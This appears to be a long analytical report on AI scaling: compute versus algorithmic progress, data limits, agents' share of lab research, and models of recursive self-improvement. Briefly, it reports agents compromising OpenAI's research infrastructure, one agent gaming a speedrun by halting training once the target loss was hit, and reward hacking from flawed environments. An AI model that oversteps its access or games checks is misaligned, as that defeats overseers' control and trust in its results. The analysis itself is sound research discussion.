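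Besides chips, reinforcement learning needs tasks and a reliable way to judge attempts at them, much as pretraining needs text. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments that provide these, and Kaplan warns that a mistake in how even one assigns rewards can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing the task. More compute would make such a mistake worse.

The first reading is therefore more accurate for a developer deciding what to do next. The second is a reasonable approximation over several years, as long as good text, tasks and methods keep pace with compute. Having several levers is not in itself a disadvantage for an intelligence explosion. When one gives diminishing returns, as reinforcement learning does near its ceiling, a better base model can raise the ceiling. Answer-time computation is also unusual because a model with access to more chips could use more of it without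 training a successor.

### How broad the gains are

A combined index can't show whether reinforcement learning improves as many abilities as pretraining does, but OpenAI's older models allow a more direct comparison. GPT-4o and o1 have the same pretraining loss, while GPT-4.5 has a lower loss but does not reason at length. The table combines their losses with test results from OpenAI's announcements of o1 and GPT-4.5. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions that earlier models did poorly on.

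| Measure | GPT-4o | o1 | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | 0.904 | 0.904 | 0.876 |
| AIME 2024 mathematics | 12% | 74% | 37% |
| SimpleQA facts | 38% | 47% | 62.5% |

o1 had the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o and solved six times as many mathematics problems, but it gained only 9 points on factual recall. GPT-4.5 gained 24 points on factual recall and improved much less than o1 at mathematics. This makes sense because longer reasoning can derive consequences of what a model has learned but can't supply facts it hasn't. Knowledge of rare facts should depend more on how much text a model was trained on and how much of it the parameters can store.

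Reasoning also improved results outside mathematics. According to *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 subjects in the MMLU exam questions. People also preferred the answers of an early version of o1 in data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not in some writing tasks. So reinforcement learning broadly improves performance on questions that reward careful reasoning, and has a smaller or less consistent effect elsewhere. *Prescriptive Scaling* found an unusually large rise in mathematics scores, which fits this pattern.

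The measures of acceleration have a similar bias. Epoch AI looked for faster progress on its general index, a combined index of mathematics tests, and METR's time horizon, which relies heavily on software tasks. Programs can easily check answers in mathematics and software, which makes both subjects convenient for testing and reinforcement learning. A faster trend on such measures could therefore overstate the improvement in abilities that are harder to check.

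Some parts of AI research, such as writing code, running experiments and finding faster algorithms, suit reinforcement learning well because a program can often measure the results within hours. Deciding which question is worth months of work gives a much slower and less certain signal. Better pretraining may help with that kind of judgement, as may training on easier tasks if the skills carry over, but none of these records measures it separately.

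## How much progress came from compute and how much from better methods

Pretraining loss can fall because a developer uses more compute or finds methods that get more out of the same compute. The loss records of OpenAI and Anthropic don't separate the two, and the difference matters a lot for an intelligence explosion. An AI system building its successor would need more chips if most of the improvement came from more chips, but it could get a long way with the chips it already had if most came from better methods.

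### Methods measured in units of compute

Researchers compare the two by converting better methods into compute. Suppose an older method needs 4 × 10²² operations to reach some loss, and a newer one needs only 10²² to reach the same loss. The newer method has a compute-equivalent gain of 4, and a training run of 10²² operations with it has an effective compute of 4 × 10²². Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain.

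If a developer uses ten times as many operations and a method that is four times as efficient, effective compute grows fortyfold. On a logarithmic scale, log 10/log 40, or 62%, of that growth comes from compute and the other 38% from the method.

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected results for more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and could use 231 of those models. They dated from 2012 to 2023 and spanned eight orders of magnitude in training compute. All were tested on how well they predicted text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly newspaper text.

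Ho and colleagues adapted the Chinchilla formula so that each parameter and each token becomes more valuable every year:

L = A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β, where N_eff = N·e^(gt) and D_eff = D·e^(ht).

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the rates at which better methods increase effective parameters and effective data. Because compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate g + h, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(g + h) years. Ho and colleagues left out the irreducible loss E because they could not estimate it from their data, and found that including it hardly changed the result.

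The estimated halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is much faster than Moore's law, the two-year doubling of computer hardware. Differences in halving time compound, so over nine years the slow end of the interval implies that methods cut the compute needed by a factor of about 190, while the fast end implies a factor of about 17 million.

Ho and colleagues estimated by extrapolation that better methods multiplied effective compute by about 22,000 from 2014 to 2023. Physical compute grew about a millionfold in the same period, so it accounts for about 58% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. They warned against relying on the 22,000 figure because no comparison in their data showed a gain even half that large.

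The researchers also estimated how much compute and better methods each contributed to the improvement from one model to another. Each share depends on the order in which the changes are assumed to happen, so they averaged over the possible orders, which gives what game theory calls the Shapley value. Between a recurrent network from 2012 and GPT-3, compute, in the form of larger models and more data, accounted for 81% of the improvement and better methods for 19%. Between the same network and a 2016 design, methods accounted for 41%. Across all the pairs, compute's share was roughly 60% to 95%.

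This approach has two problems. As in other comparisons of published models, compute and methods improved together, so their effects are hard to separate. A 2025 analysis by Whitfill suggests that correcting for this could reduce the estimated gain by about a factor of ten. The formula also assumes that a year of progress saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues tried versions that relaxed this assumption, and these fitted almost as well, so we can't tell from the historical data whether the assumption is true.

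### Innovations tested one at a time

Experiments can settle how much progress came from compute and how much from better methods, at least for small models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained models with and without the main innovations of the period and measured how much compute each innovation saved.

Most of the changes in method saved very little compute. Newer activation functions, position encodings, normalization and optimizers each improved compute efficiency by a factor of less than 2 in a small transformer. The gains also overlapped, so multiplying the separate estimates overstated the total. Including the switch to the transformer from the LSTM (an earlier design that reads text one token at a time), the estimates multiplied to a 21.7-fold gain, but Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold gain when they combined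 the changes in one model.

They then trained each design at a range of sizes. A transformer without the later improvements got better with compute at nearly the same rate as a modern one, so those improvements saved about the same proportion of compute at every size tested. The LSTM fell further behind, needing 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

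If these trends extend to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, replacing the LSTM with an early transformer gives a 352-fold gain. Dividing compute between parameters and data as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, instead of as Kaplan and colleagues had, multiplies that gain by 3.7, and all other changes multiply it by only 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, and on a logarithmic scale 88% of it comes from the first two changes, whose value grows with scale. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain may be only about 20-fold, less than hardware alone would provide in a decade under Moore's law.

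The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and training a model of that size on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 10¹⁷ operations. The 2023 figures are extrapolated to roughly 100,000 times that much compute. Researchers have also spent much less effort on scaling LSTMs well, so better settings might narrow the gap. If the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents is off by a quarter, the two large changes still account for most of the gain, but the exact multipliers are unreliable. 3,360 is also 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, which leaves room for better data, better tokenizers and untested innovations.

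### A saving of 2 that becomes 20

When a method's gain depends on scale, it is hard to divide the credit for progress between compute and the method. Suppose a new method has a gain of 2 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 20 in a run of 10²⁴, rising smoothly in between. Its discoverers never improve it, but they use ten times as much compute each year.

| Year | Compute | Gain over old method | Effective compute |
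|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁰ | 2.0 | 2.0 × 10²⁰ |
| 1 | 10²¹ | 3.6 | 3.6 × 10²¹ |
| 2 | 10²² | 6.3 | 6.3 × 10²² |
| 3 | 10²³ | 11.2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 4 | 10²⁴ | 20.0 | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |

Anyone who plots the gain against the year will find methods improving by 78% a year, although the only discovery came in year 0.

The new-method run of 10²⁴ operations has 200,000 times the effective compute of an old-method run of 10²⁰. If the developer switches methods before scaling up, the method contributes a factor of 2 and compute contributes 100,000; if the developer scales up first, the method contributes 20 and compute 10,000. On a logarithmic scale, the method's share is therefore 6% or 25% for the same two models, depending on the order. A Shapley average gives the method a factor of √(2 × 20), or about 6.3, and a share of 15%. This is a reasonable compromise, but no experiment could show that it is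 the right one.

Even the total progress depends on the unit. The table expresses everything as the compute the old method would need, which gives a factor of 200,000 between the two models. If we use the compute the new method would need, the old run of 10²⁰ operations is equivalent to about 5.7 × 10¹⁹, and the factor is 17,000.

Gundlach and colleagues found the same problem in their own extrapolations. Sparse transformers gain about 63% a year over LSTMs as compute grows, but their gain over ordinary dense transformers stays constant at about 2x, so the rate of progress is zero when dense transformers are the baseline.

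The distortion is smaller when developers compare methods often. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a company that trains its best model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. If the 2025 method would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, better methods gave a gain of about 3.3 times that year. If the company instead tests the 2026 method with 10²⁵ operations, it might find a gain of only 2.5 times. Davidson's general point is sound, because a comparison between successive years includes only one year's growth in compute, while a comparison with an LSTM from 2012 includes more than a decade's.

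### What counts as a better method

In 2026 a debate on internet forums turned to what these rates measure. Byrnes compared three well-known figures that seem to agree in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Ho and colleagues had a halving time of about eight months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that methods were improving about fourfold a year, which is a halving time of six months. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that the price of a given benchmark score was falling five- to tenfold a year, and estimated that better algorithms accounted for about threefold a year.

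Byrnes argues that the agreement is a coincidence. The price of a benchmark score is the cost of running a finished model, which can fall without any improvement in training. Byrnes thinks the main cause of the threefold fall is distillation, in which developers train small models on the output of large ones. As the large models improve, the small ones improve too, so a cheap model reaches a score that once required an expensive one.

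Amodei's figure may include work on using hardware well, such as keeping chips busy or storing numbers with fewer bits. Byrnes warns that these gains are easy to count twice. Suppose a laboratory uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, then buys more chips, and the share drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. If engineers restore it to 60%, that is a 1.5-fold improvement, but anyone who counts all the new chips as growth in compute has already included it. Gains from keeping chips busy are also limited, since no chip can run faster than its theoretical speed.

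The remaining gains came from improvements to the learning method itself. Byrnes estimates that these, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, amount to less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year. Byrnes has no experience training language models and calls the estimate quick, but other evidence is not far from it. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as possible, with the size of the model and its data kept the same. Entrants' results suggest that the compute needed has fallen about 1.6-fold a year since 2019.

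Better data may matter more than better models and training recipes. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models with combinations of the two. Loss is not comparable across different texts, so they used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data raised the average score by 12.0, and six years of better models and training recipes raised it by 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent.

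This fits reasonably well with a case that Byrnes examined. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and nanochat, a recent model, matches it on reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that the drop came from cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), better learning methods (5), better use of hardware (2.5) and better data (8). Patel and Han's later experiments also found a larger gain from data than from models.

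Patel and Han expect better data to help large models less, because they have enough capacity to learn from poor text as well as good. If so, the gain from filtering shrinks with scale while the gain from the transformer grows, and the balance between data and design at 10¹⁹ operations is weak evidence about the balance at 10²⁵.

They also point out that much research on model design was meant to make larger training runs possible, not to save compute. As networks get larger and runs get longer, training tends to become unstable or the chips run out of memory. Methods that prevent these failures let developers use amounts of compute that would otherwise have been useless, so it would be odd to credit the results to compute alone. Such a method has no well-defined compute-equivalent gain, because the older method could not have finished the run with any amount of compute.

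### The sudden drop in OpenAI's loss

Cotra and Denain found a sevenfold acceleration by fitting two straight lines to OpenAI's losses. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. According to 机器之心, METR puts the true ratio between about 4 and 10, and found no similar acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index.

More compute alone is an unlikely explanation. Under an ordinary scaling law, each tenfold increase in effective compute removes the same fraction of the loss above its floor. For loss to fall seven times as fast, the logarithm of effective compute has to grow at least seven times as fast. If effective compute had been tripling every year, it would now have to grow more than 2,000-fold (3⁷) every year. It is hard to believe that better chips could produce that growth, and nearly as hard to believe that better methods could.

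The ratio is less startling if progress before 2026 was unusually slow. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used chips it couldn't use well before. gw doesn't claim to know this happened, but faults METR for leaving the explanation out.

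If OpenAI was catching up, the average over the whole period is a better guide than either slope. Loss fell by about 0.23 between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, or nearly 0.06 a year. Anthropic's record supports the idea that some of the jump is specific to OpenAI. According to figures 机器之心 reports, Anthropic's loss fell about twice as fast from April to November 2026 as over the previous three years, a clear acceleration but much smaller than OpenAI's.

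Catching up could still involve any mixture of compute and methods. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase thinks greater compute efficiency is a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. To check this for OpenAI's models, outsiders would need to know each model's training compute. Ideally they would also know the loss of a 2024 method run at 2026 scale and of a 2026 method run at 2024 scale, because a single comparison can't separate the effects of compute and methods, as the example above shows.

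### Frontier models below 10²⁶ operations

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish said that most of the year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. McCandlish added that outsiders tend to overestimate this compute and that better algorithms produced much of the recent gain in ability, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

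Training Meta's largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024. The training compute of notable models had been growing about 4.1-fold a year, and two more years at that rate would have brought the figure to about 6 × 10²⁶. Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than a sixth of that, and at most 2.6 times as much as Llama 3, a far weaker model. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in any single training run.

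The word "most" allows for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov notes that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶. Those are also among the models with the lowest losses, so if they did exceed 10²⁶, compute still made some difference among the best models. A laboratory can also use far more compute finding a method than training a model with it. The compute for one model's training doesn't include the failed experiments behind its method, or the work of other models that wrote some of its training text.

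The disclosure was also part of an argument about regulation. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed lowering it to 10²⁵. McCandlish acknowledged that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. That makes the disclosed figure less likely to be just self-promotion, but Anthropic can't see its rivals' data, so it is guessing about their efficiency.

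All this weakens the claim that raw compute is the single lever. The controlled experiments are still good evidence that more compute lowers loss when the method is held fixed. But how much it lowers loss depends on the method, and better methods can raise ability while compute stays the same. Effective compute is a better guide to ability than raw compute because it also accounts for improvements in methods. Developers can buy more chips, but they can't set effective compute at will because it also depends on discovering better methods.

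Discovering better methods also depends on compute. A method whose advantage grows with scale may look unremarkable, or even harmful, in a small trial, so a researcher without many chips could easily discard one as important as the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute would slow both the discovery of such methods and the benefit from them. An AI system restricted to the chips of a large laboratory could still test methods at the scale where they matter and get their full value at that scale, but it would miss the extra gains that growing compute has added to old discoveries every year.

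## Which parts of scaling AI systems already carry out

So far, people have decided how much compute and data to use for a language model and which methods to train it with. But AI agents already do much of the daily work at the laboratories that build them. Whether AI is already scaling itself depends partly on what "itself" means.

### What self-scaling could mean

In the most literal version, a model changes its own weights, or parameters. An agent with enough chips and permission to edit its weights could train itself further on text or tasks it chose. But developers normally keep a released model's weights fixed. Further training also changes the values of the parameters without adding more of them, and a much larger network usually needs a new pretraining run.

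Running more copies, or letting each copy reason for longer, is far quicker because it needs only chips that are already switched on. Agents do this routinely. OpenAI's September report *Research acceleration* (2026) counts researchers who have four or more agents working at once, including subagents started by other agents. The gain lasts only as long as the chips are available, unless someone uses the results to train a model.

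Training a successor is closest to what Good had in mind. It produces a different model, but Good's argument doesn't require a machine to improve itself.

An AI system can also contribute to scaling through a company. If customers pay for the system's work, the company can spend the money on chips and train a larger model. The system does not control this scaling, because directors, lenders and suppliers decide how many chips the company gets.

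### Chips, power and money

Chips are the slowest input to increase. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At the 2.5-fold rate, a tenfold increase takes about two and a half years. Capacity to run agents has grown faster, largely because of newer chips. Epoch AI estimated that it grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, counting all chips sold to date.

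Much of the work behind these figures is physical. Factories have to make the chips and their memory, builders have to put up data centres, and utilities have to connect them to the grid. The largest data centre operating in September 2026, Colossus 2, had an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers. Scaling also requires loans, building permits and export licences, and people can refuse to grant any of them. AI can help with chip design and paperwork, but it can't yet do the construction.

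An agent with a payment account could rent chips within minutes. That would give the agent more compute, but it would not increase the world's total, since someone else would otherwise have used the chips.

People at a laboratory can redirect or stop its chips within days. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August, OpenAI imposed extra security rules on its Astra model because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the next week, the chips allotted to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

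OpenAI's staff could therefore stop the work, but only after agents had interfered with the systems running them. The need for permission is a weaker barrier than a shortage of chips because agents may find a way around it.

Agents also use chips that a laboratory could otherwise use for training. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent use a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). That is $600,000 over 250 working days, although OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. Asked in a survey what they would sacrifice to keep the best coding agents, researchers gave a median answer of 40% of the team's staff or 30% of its compute. The question was hypothetical, so the answers show how much researchers value agents, not how much research the agents produce.

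### Text and other data

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public human text, and that developers would run out of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough text to train a dense model with 15 trillion parameters, which would take about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations. The largest recent run used an estimated 1.3 × 10²⁷, about a twentieth of that. Developers who train smaller models for longer would reach the limit sooner.

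People can't quickly write much more text, but AI systems can generate it at almost any speed. Errors can build up, however, when models train on that text. In what researchers call model collapse, each model in a series trains only on the previous one's output, and rare words and facts tend to disappear first, followed eventually by most of the variety.

A very simple "model" shows why, and also why the result depends on how developers reuse the text. Suppose the model consists of one number, the average height in a population, estimated from *n* people. If heights have variance σ², the estimate has an error variance of σ²/n. The model then invents *n* new people around its estimate, the next model estimates the average from those alone, and so on. Each generation adds a fresh error of the same size, so after *k* generations the error variance is

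k·σ²/n.

If each generation instead keeps all the earlier data, including the real people, the new error in generation *k* shifts the average by only 1/k as much. The error variance becomes

(σ²/n)·(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²),

which never exceeds 1.645·σ²/n. After ten generations, replacing the data has made the error variance ten times as large, while keeping it has made it only 1.55 times as large. This is the main reply to fears of collapse, since developers have no reason to throw away their human text.

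The error doesn't fall below that of the original sample in either case, because the invented people add no information about anyone's height. Model-written data can teach a model something new only if information comes in from elsewhere. A stronger model can write training material for a weaker one, as happened with Phi. Automatic tests can pick out the few attempts that work, which gives the next model reliable examples of things its predecessor rarely got right. Experiments can supply previously unknown results.

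AI systems can already produce large amounts of useful data in mathematics and programming with little human help. In subjects without automatic checks, selecting the useful data is still slow.

### Tasks that researchers hand to agents

An AI could improve methods faster than any other input, and OpenAI's reports contain the most detailed figures on how much of this work agents do.

In October 2026, agents completed, without anyone stepping in, an estimated 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work. From 1 August to 18 October, it was 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

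These rates cover only the tasks researchers chose to delegate. EconoTimes reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they assigned, so the rise alone does not show that the agents improved. Such a change could have a large effect. If agents succeed at 79% of one kind of task and 25% of another, increasing the easier kind's share from 10% to 40% of the total raises the overall success rate from 30% to 47%, with no change in ability. The agents very likely did improve, but these figures don't show by how much.

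Judging success is also difficult. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded, and left out uncertain cases. In the six months before that report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to intervene at least once.

OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. The system finishes about a third of its day-long assignments unaided, so it still needs plenty of supervision.

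### Choosing experiments

Besides finishing tasks that someone else has defined, a researcher has to decide which experiment to run next and what to conclude from it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested these decisions separately from programming skill. The person or model being tested described experiments in words, and the same AI coding agent carried them out for everyone on one Nvidia H100 chip. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time and 120 hours in total.

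The eight tasks included selecting pretraining text, pretraining a language model and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading relevant research beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. The best attempt became the standard for that task.

The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, including the coding agent and the chip, while the experts' runs cost $9,123. The interval is wide because results on individual tasks often differed by orders of magnitude, and there were only eight tasks.

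Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final solutions has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. So the speed at which models reach a given quality is improving much faster than the quality of their final solutions. Greater speed gets more out of a fixed supply of chips, so it is directly relevant to scaling, but better solutions may matter more for discovering something like the transformer.

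Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI system classify the originality of 540 solutions that models submitted. Neither these nor the experts' solutions contained a component new to the literature. Of the experts' solutions, 72% combined known components and 20% followed a known recipe. The tasks may leave little room for invention, so these results aren't good evidence that the experts were more creative.

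The models had other weaknesses. The best experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts had been able to see the rule. Still, frontier research usually lacks a clear score, so models would probably do worse there than on TasteVal.

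Longer reasoning may make up for some of this. Making Opus 5.0 think more between experiments raised its compute efficiency by an estimated 38% and its cost by 53%, but the interval for the gain included zero. If the gain is real, a system could use spare chips to reason longer and choose better experiments.

TasteVal leaves out the choice of which problems to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer to testing this by having models pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. On 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would agree 77% of the time. A model could disagree with researchers and still be right, because the proposals they prefer are not always the ones that later succeed. But these results provide no evidence that models choose problems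 as well as people do.

### Records in a public contest

The NanoGPT speedrun, the public training contest, provides a long history of human effort for comparison. From May 2024 to March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Fairly routine changes, such as adopting a new software library or adjusting a setting, account for about 21-fold of this. More original ideas appeared throughout. One early record introduced Muon, an optimizer that developers later used in large models such as Kimi K2.

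Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. One agent found that the code had been silently ignoring a setting for months, which the human contributors had missed. None of the four introduced a deep new idea, but many recent records set by people alone didn't either. The agents' developers have not disclosed how much compute they used or how many attempts failed, so the records show that agents can contribute but not how efficiently.

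Comparing agents with people by cost is more informative. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it improves a result by as much as people would for the same money. The agent is the better choice only below that budget. Interviews with two leading contributors and an AI system's estimates of the time spent on each record suggest that people need about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, to achieve a 1% speedup.

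Six models then worked on the contest with 32 chips, budgets of up to $10,000 each and a record from March 2026 as the starting point. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains vanished when evaluators reran the results. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a speedup of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 about 1%. Their horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
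|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The best estimate, in the middle row, is small compared with the roughly $250,000 of labour that people had put into the contest. The contest's maintainer would accept about 70% of the agents' ideas, which accounted for 50% to 60% of the speedup, but described them as mostly adjusting settings. One rejected trick stopped training as soon as a test reached the target loss.

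These results are already dated. On TasteVal, Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 and Opus 5.5 had one of 2.3, so newer models would probably do better in the contest too. The experiment also tested agents working alone, so it doesn't measure how much faster a person could set records with an agent's help, which is the more common arrangement in laboratories.

### From finished tasks to a faster laboratory

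The time a researcher saves by delegating tasks to agents depends as much on how long it takes to find errors as on the agents' success rate, so an agent that completes half of its tasks does not double the researcher's output. Suppose a researcher delegates ten three-hour tasks and the agents complete 46% of them. If each result takes an hour to check and the researcher has to redo the failures from scratch, the work takes about 26 hours instead of 30. If each check takes 15 minutes, the work takes about 19 hours.

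The work that agents don't speed up also limits how much faster research can go. If agents did half of a laboratory's work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only twice as fast. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, and compute may become one too.

The best attempt to measure the effect on a whole laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on models, compute, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's score on its capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

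METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. If that estimate is right, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times its old pace.

Both numbers are uncertain. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gives 1.4 times. The index covers only well-defined tasks. METR had no comparable laboratory without AI assistance, so the 80% is a judgement based on interviews and records. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

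Anthropic's own figures provide a rough check. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Anthropic weights tasks by how long they would take people. If that 26% took people no time and AI helped with nothing else, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast. A speedup close to 1.9 would therefore require AI to help a lot with the work that people still lead, or to do work that nobody would otherwise have done, both of which are plausible. But the low share in February makes it harder to attribute most of the faster progress in late 2025 to AI, and METR also thinks that other causes mattered more then.

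### Who does each part in late 2026

AI systems now do much of the routine work of training models, usually with a person checking the result. They write code, monitor training runs and repair broken experiments. At OpenAI, attendance has fallen at several teams' office hours for researchers with technical problems, and one team has stopped holding them.

People and AI work together to design experiments and find better methods. OpenAI interviewed some of its researchers, who credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped produce key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. The Rundown AI reports that one researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last. The researchers also complained about the agents' research judgement, which fits the weaker results on choosing between proposals.

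Neither an AI system nor a researcher using one can carry out a large increase in scale alone. A company, its investors and its suppliers have to obtain the chips and power, and managers have to commit them to a training run. High-level planning accounts for only a tiny share of the text that OpenAI's agents produce, and people still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model. This division of work exists partly because the agents can't yet do some of these tasks well, and partly because companies choose to keep the authority with people. A company could change that choice much faster than it could build a data centre.

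## Mathematical models of AI improving its successors

A laboratory that works faster with AI doesn't necessarily keep accelerating. If Anthropic's progress stays at the roughly doubled pace that METR estimated, the company makes about as much progress each year as it used to make in two, without an intelligence explosion. Good's argument depends on each improvement bringing the next one sooner, and several researchers have built small mathematical models to work out under what conditions that would happen.

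### Software, chip designs and chip factories

AI could help build better AI by improving software, chip technology or chip production, and each of these has its own feedback loop. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, compares the delays in these loops and includes guesses about how likely each is to keep accelerating on its own once AI does all the work.

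| Loop | What AI improves | Input that changes | Main delay | Chance of accelerating alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and later training | Effective compute, with the same chips | About three months to train a new model | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Chip designs and manufacturing methods | Computing power per chip | Many months to produce enough new chips | About 65% |
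| Chip production | Mines, factories and the robots that run them | Number of chips | Years to build factories | About 80% |

Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 90% if all three feedback loops are running. Their estimates leave out regulation, wars and other human obstacles.

The two chip loops increase training compute, which a developer can use for more parameters and, if there is enough text, more training tokens. The software loop gets more out of the same chips. Most of the modelling concerns this loop because it has the shortest delays and needs no new factories. AI will probably also take over this work first, since all of it happens on computers the laboratories already control.

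### A model of the software loop

The simplest model comes from Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, and it starts at the point where AI can do all the research. Let S be the quality of the software, measured by how much AI research a fixed stock of chips can do. S doubles if the same chips can run twice as many equally good AI researchers, or if the researchers improve enough to have the same effect. Let R be all the research done so far. The model makes two assumptions:

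- S is proportional to R^r, so each doubling of cumulative research brings r doublings of software quality.
- The research done per month is proportional to S, because the number of chips is fixed and AI does all the work.

By the first assumption, S doubles when R grows by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. By the second, twice as much research gets done per month. Dividing one by the other, each doubling takes

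2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If r = 1.5, the next doubling needs 1.59 times as much research, but the workforce has doubled, so it takes only 0.79 times as long. If r = 0.7, it needs 2.69 times as much research and takes 1.35 times as long. The table follows this through for a first doubling that takes 30 days.

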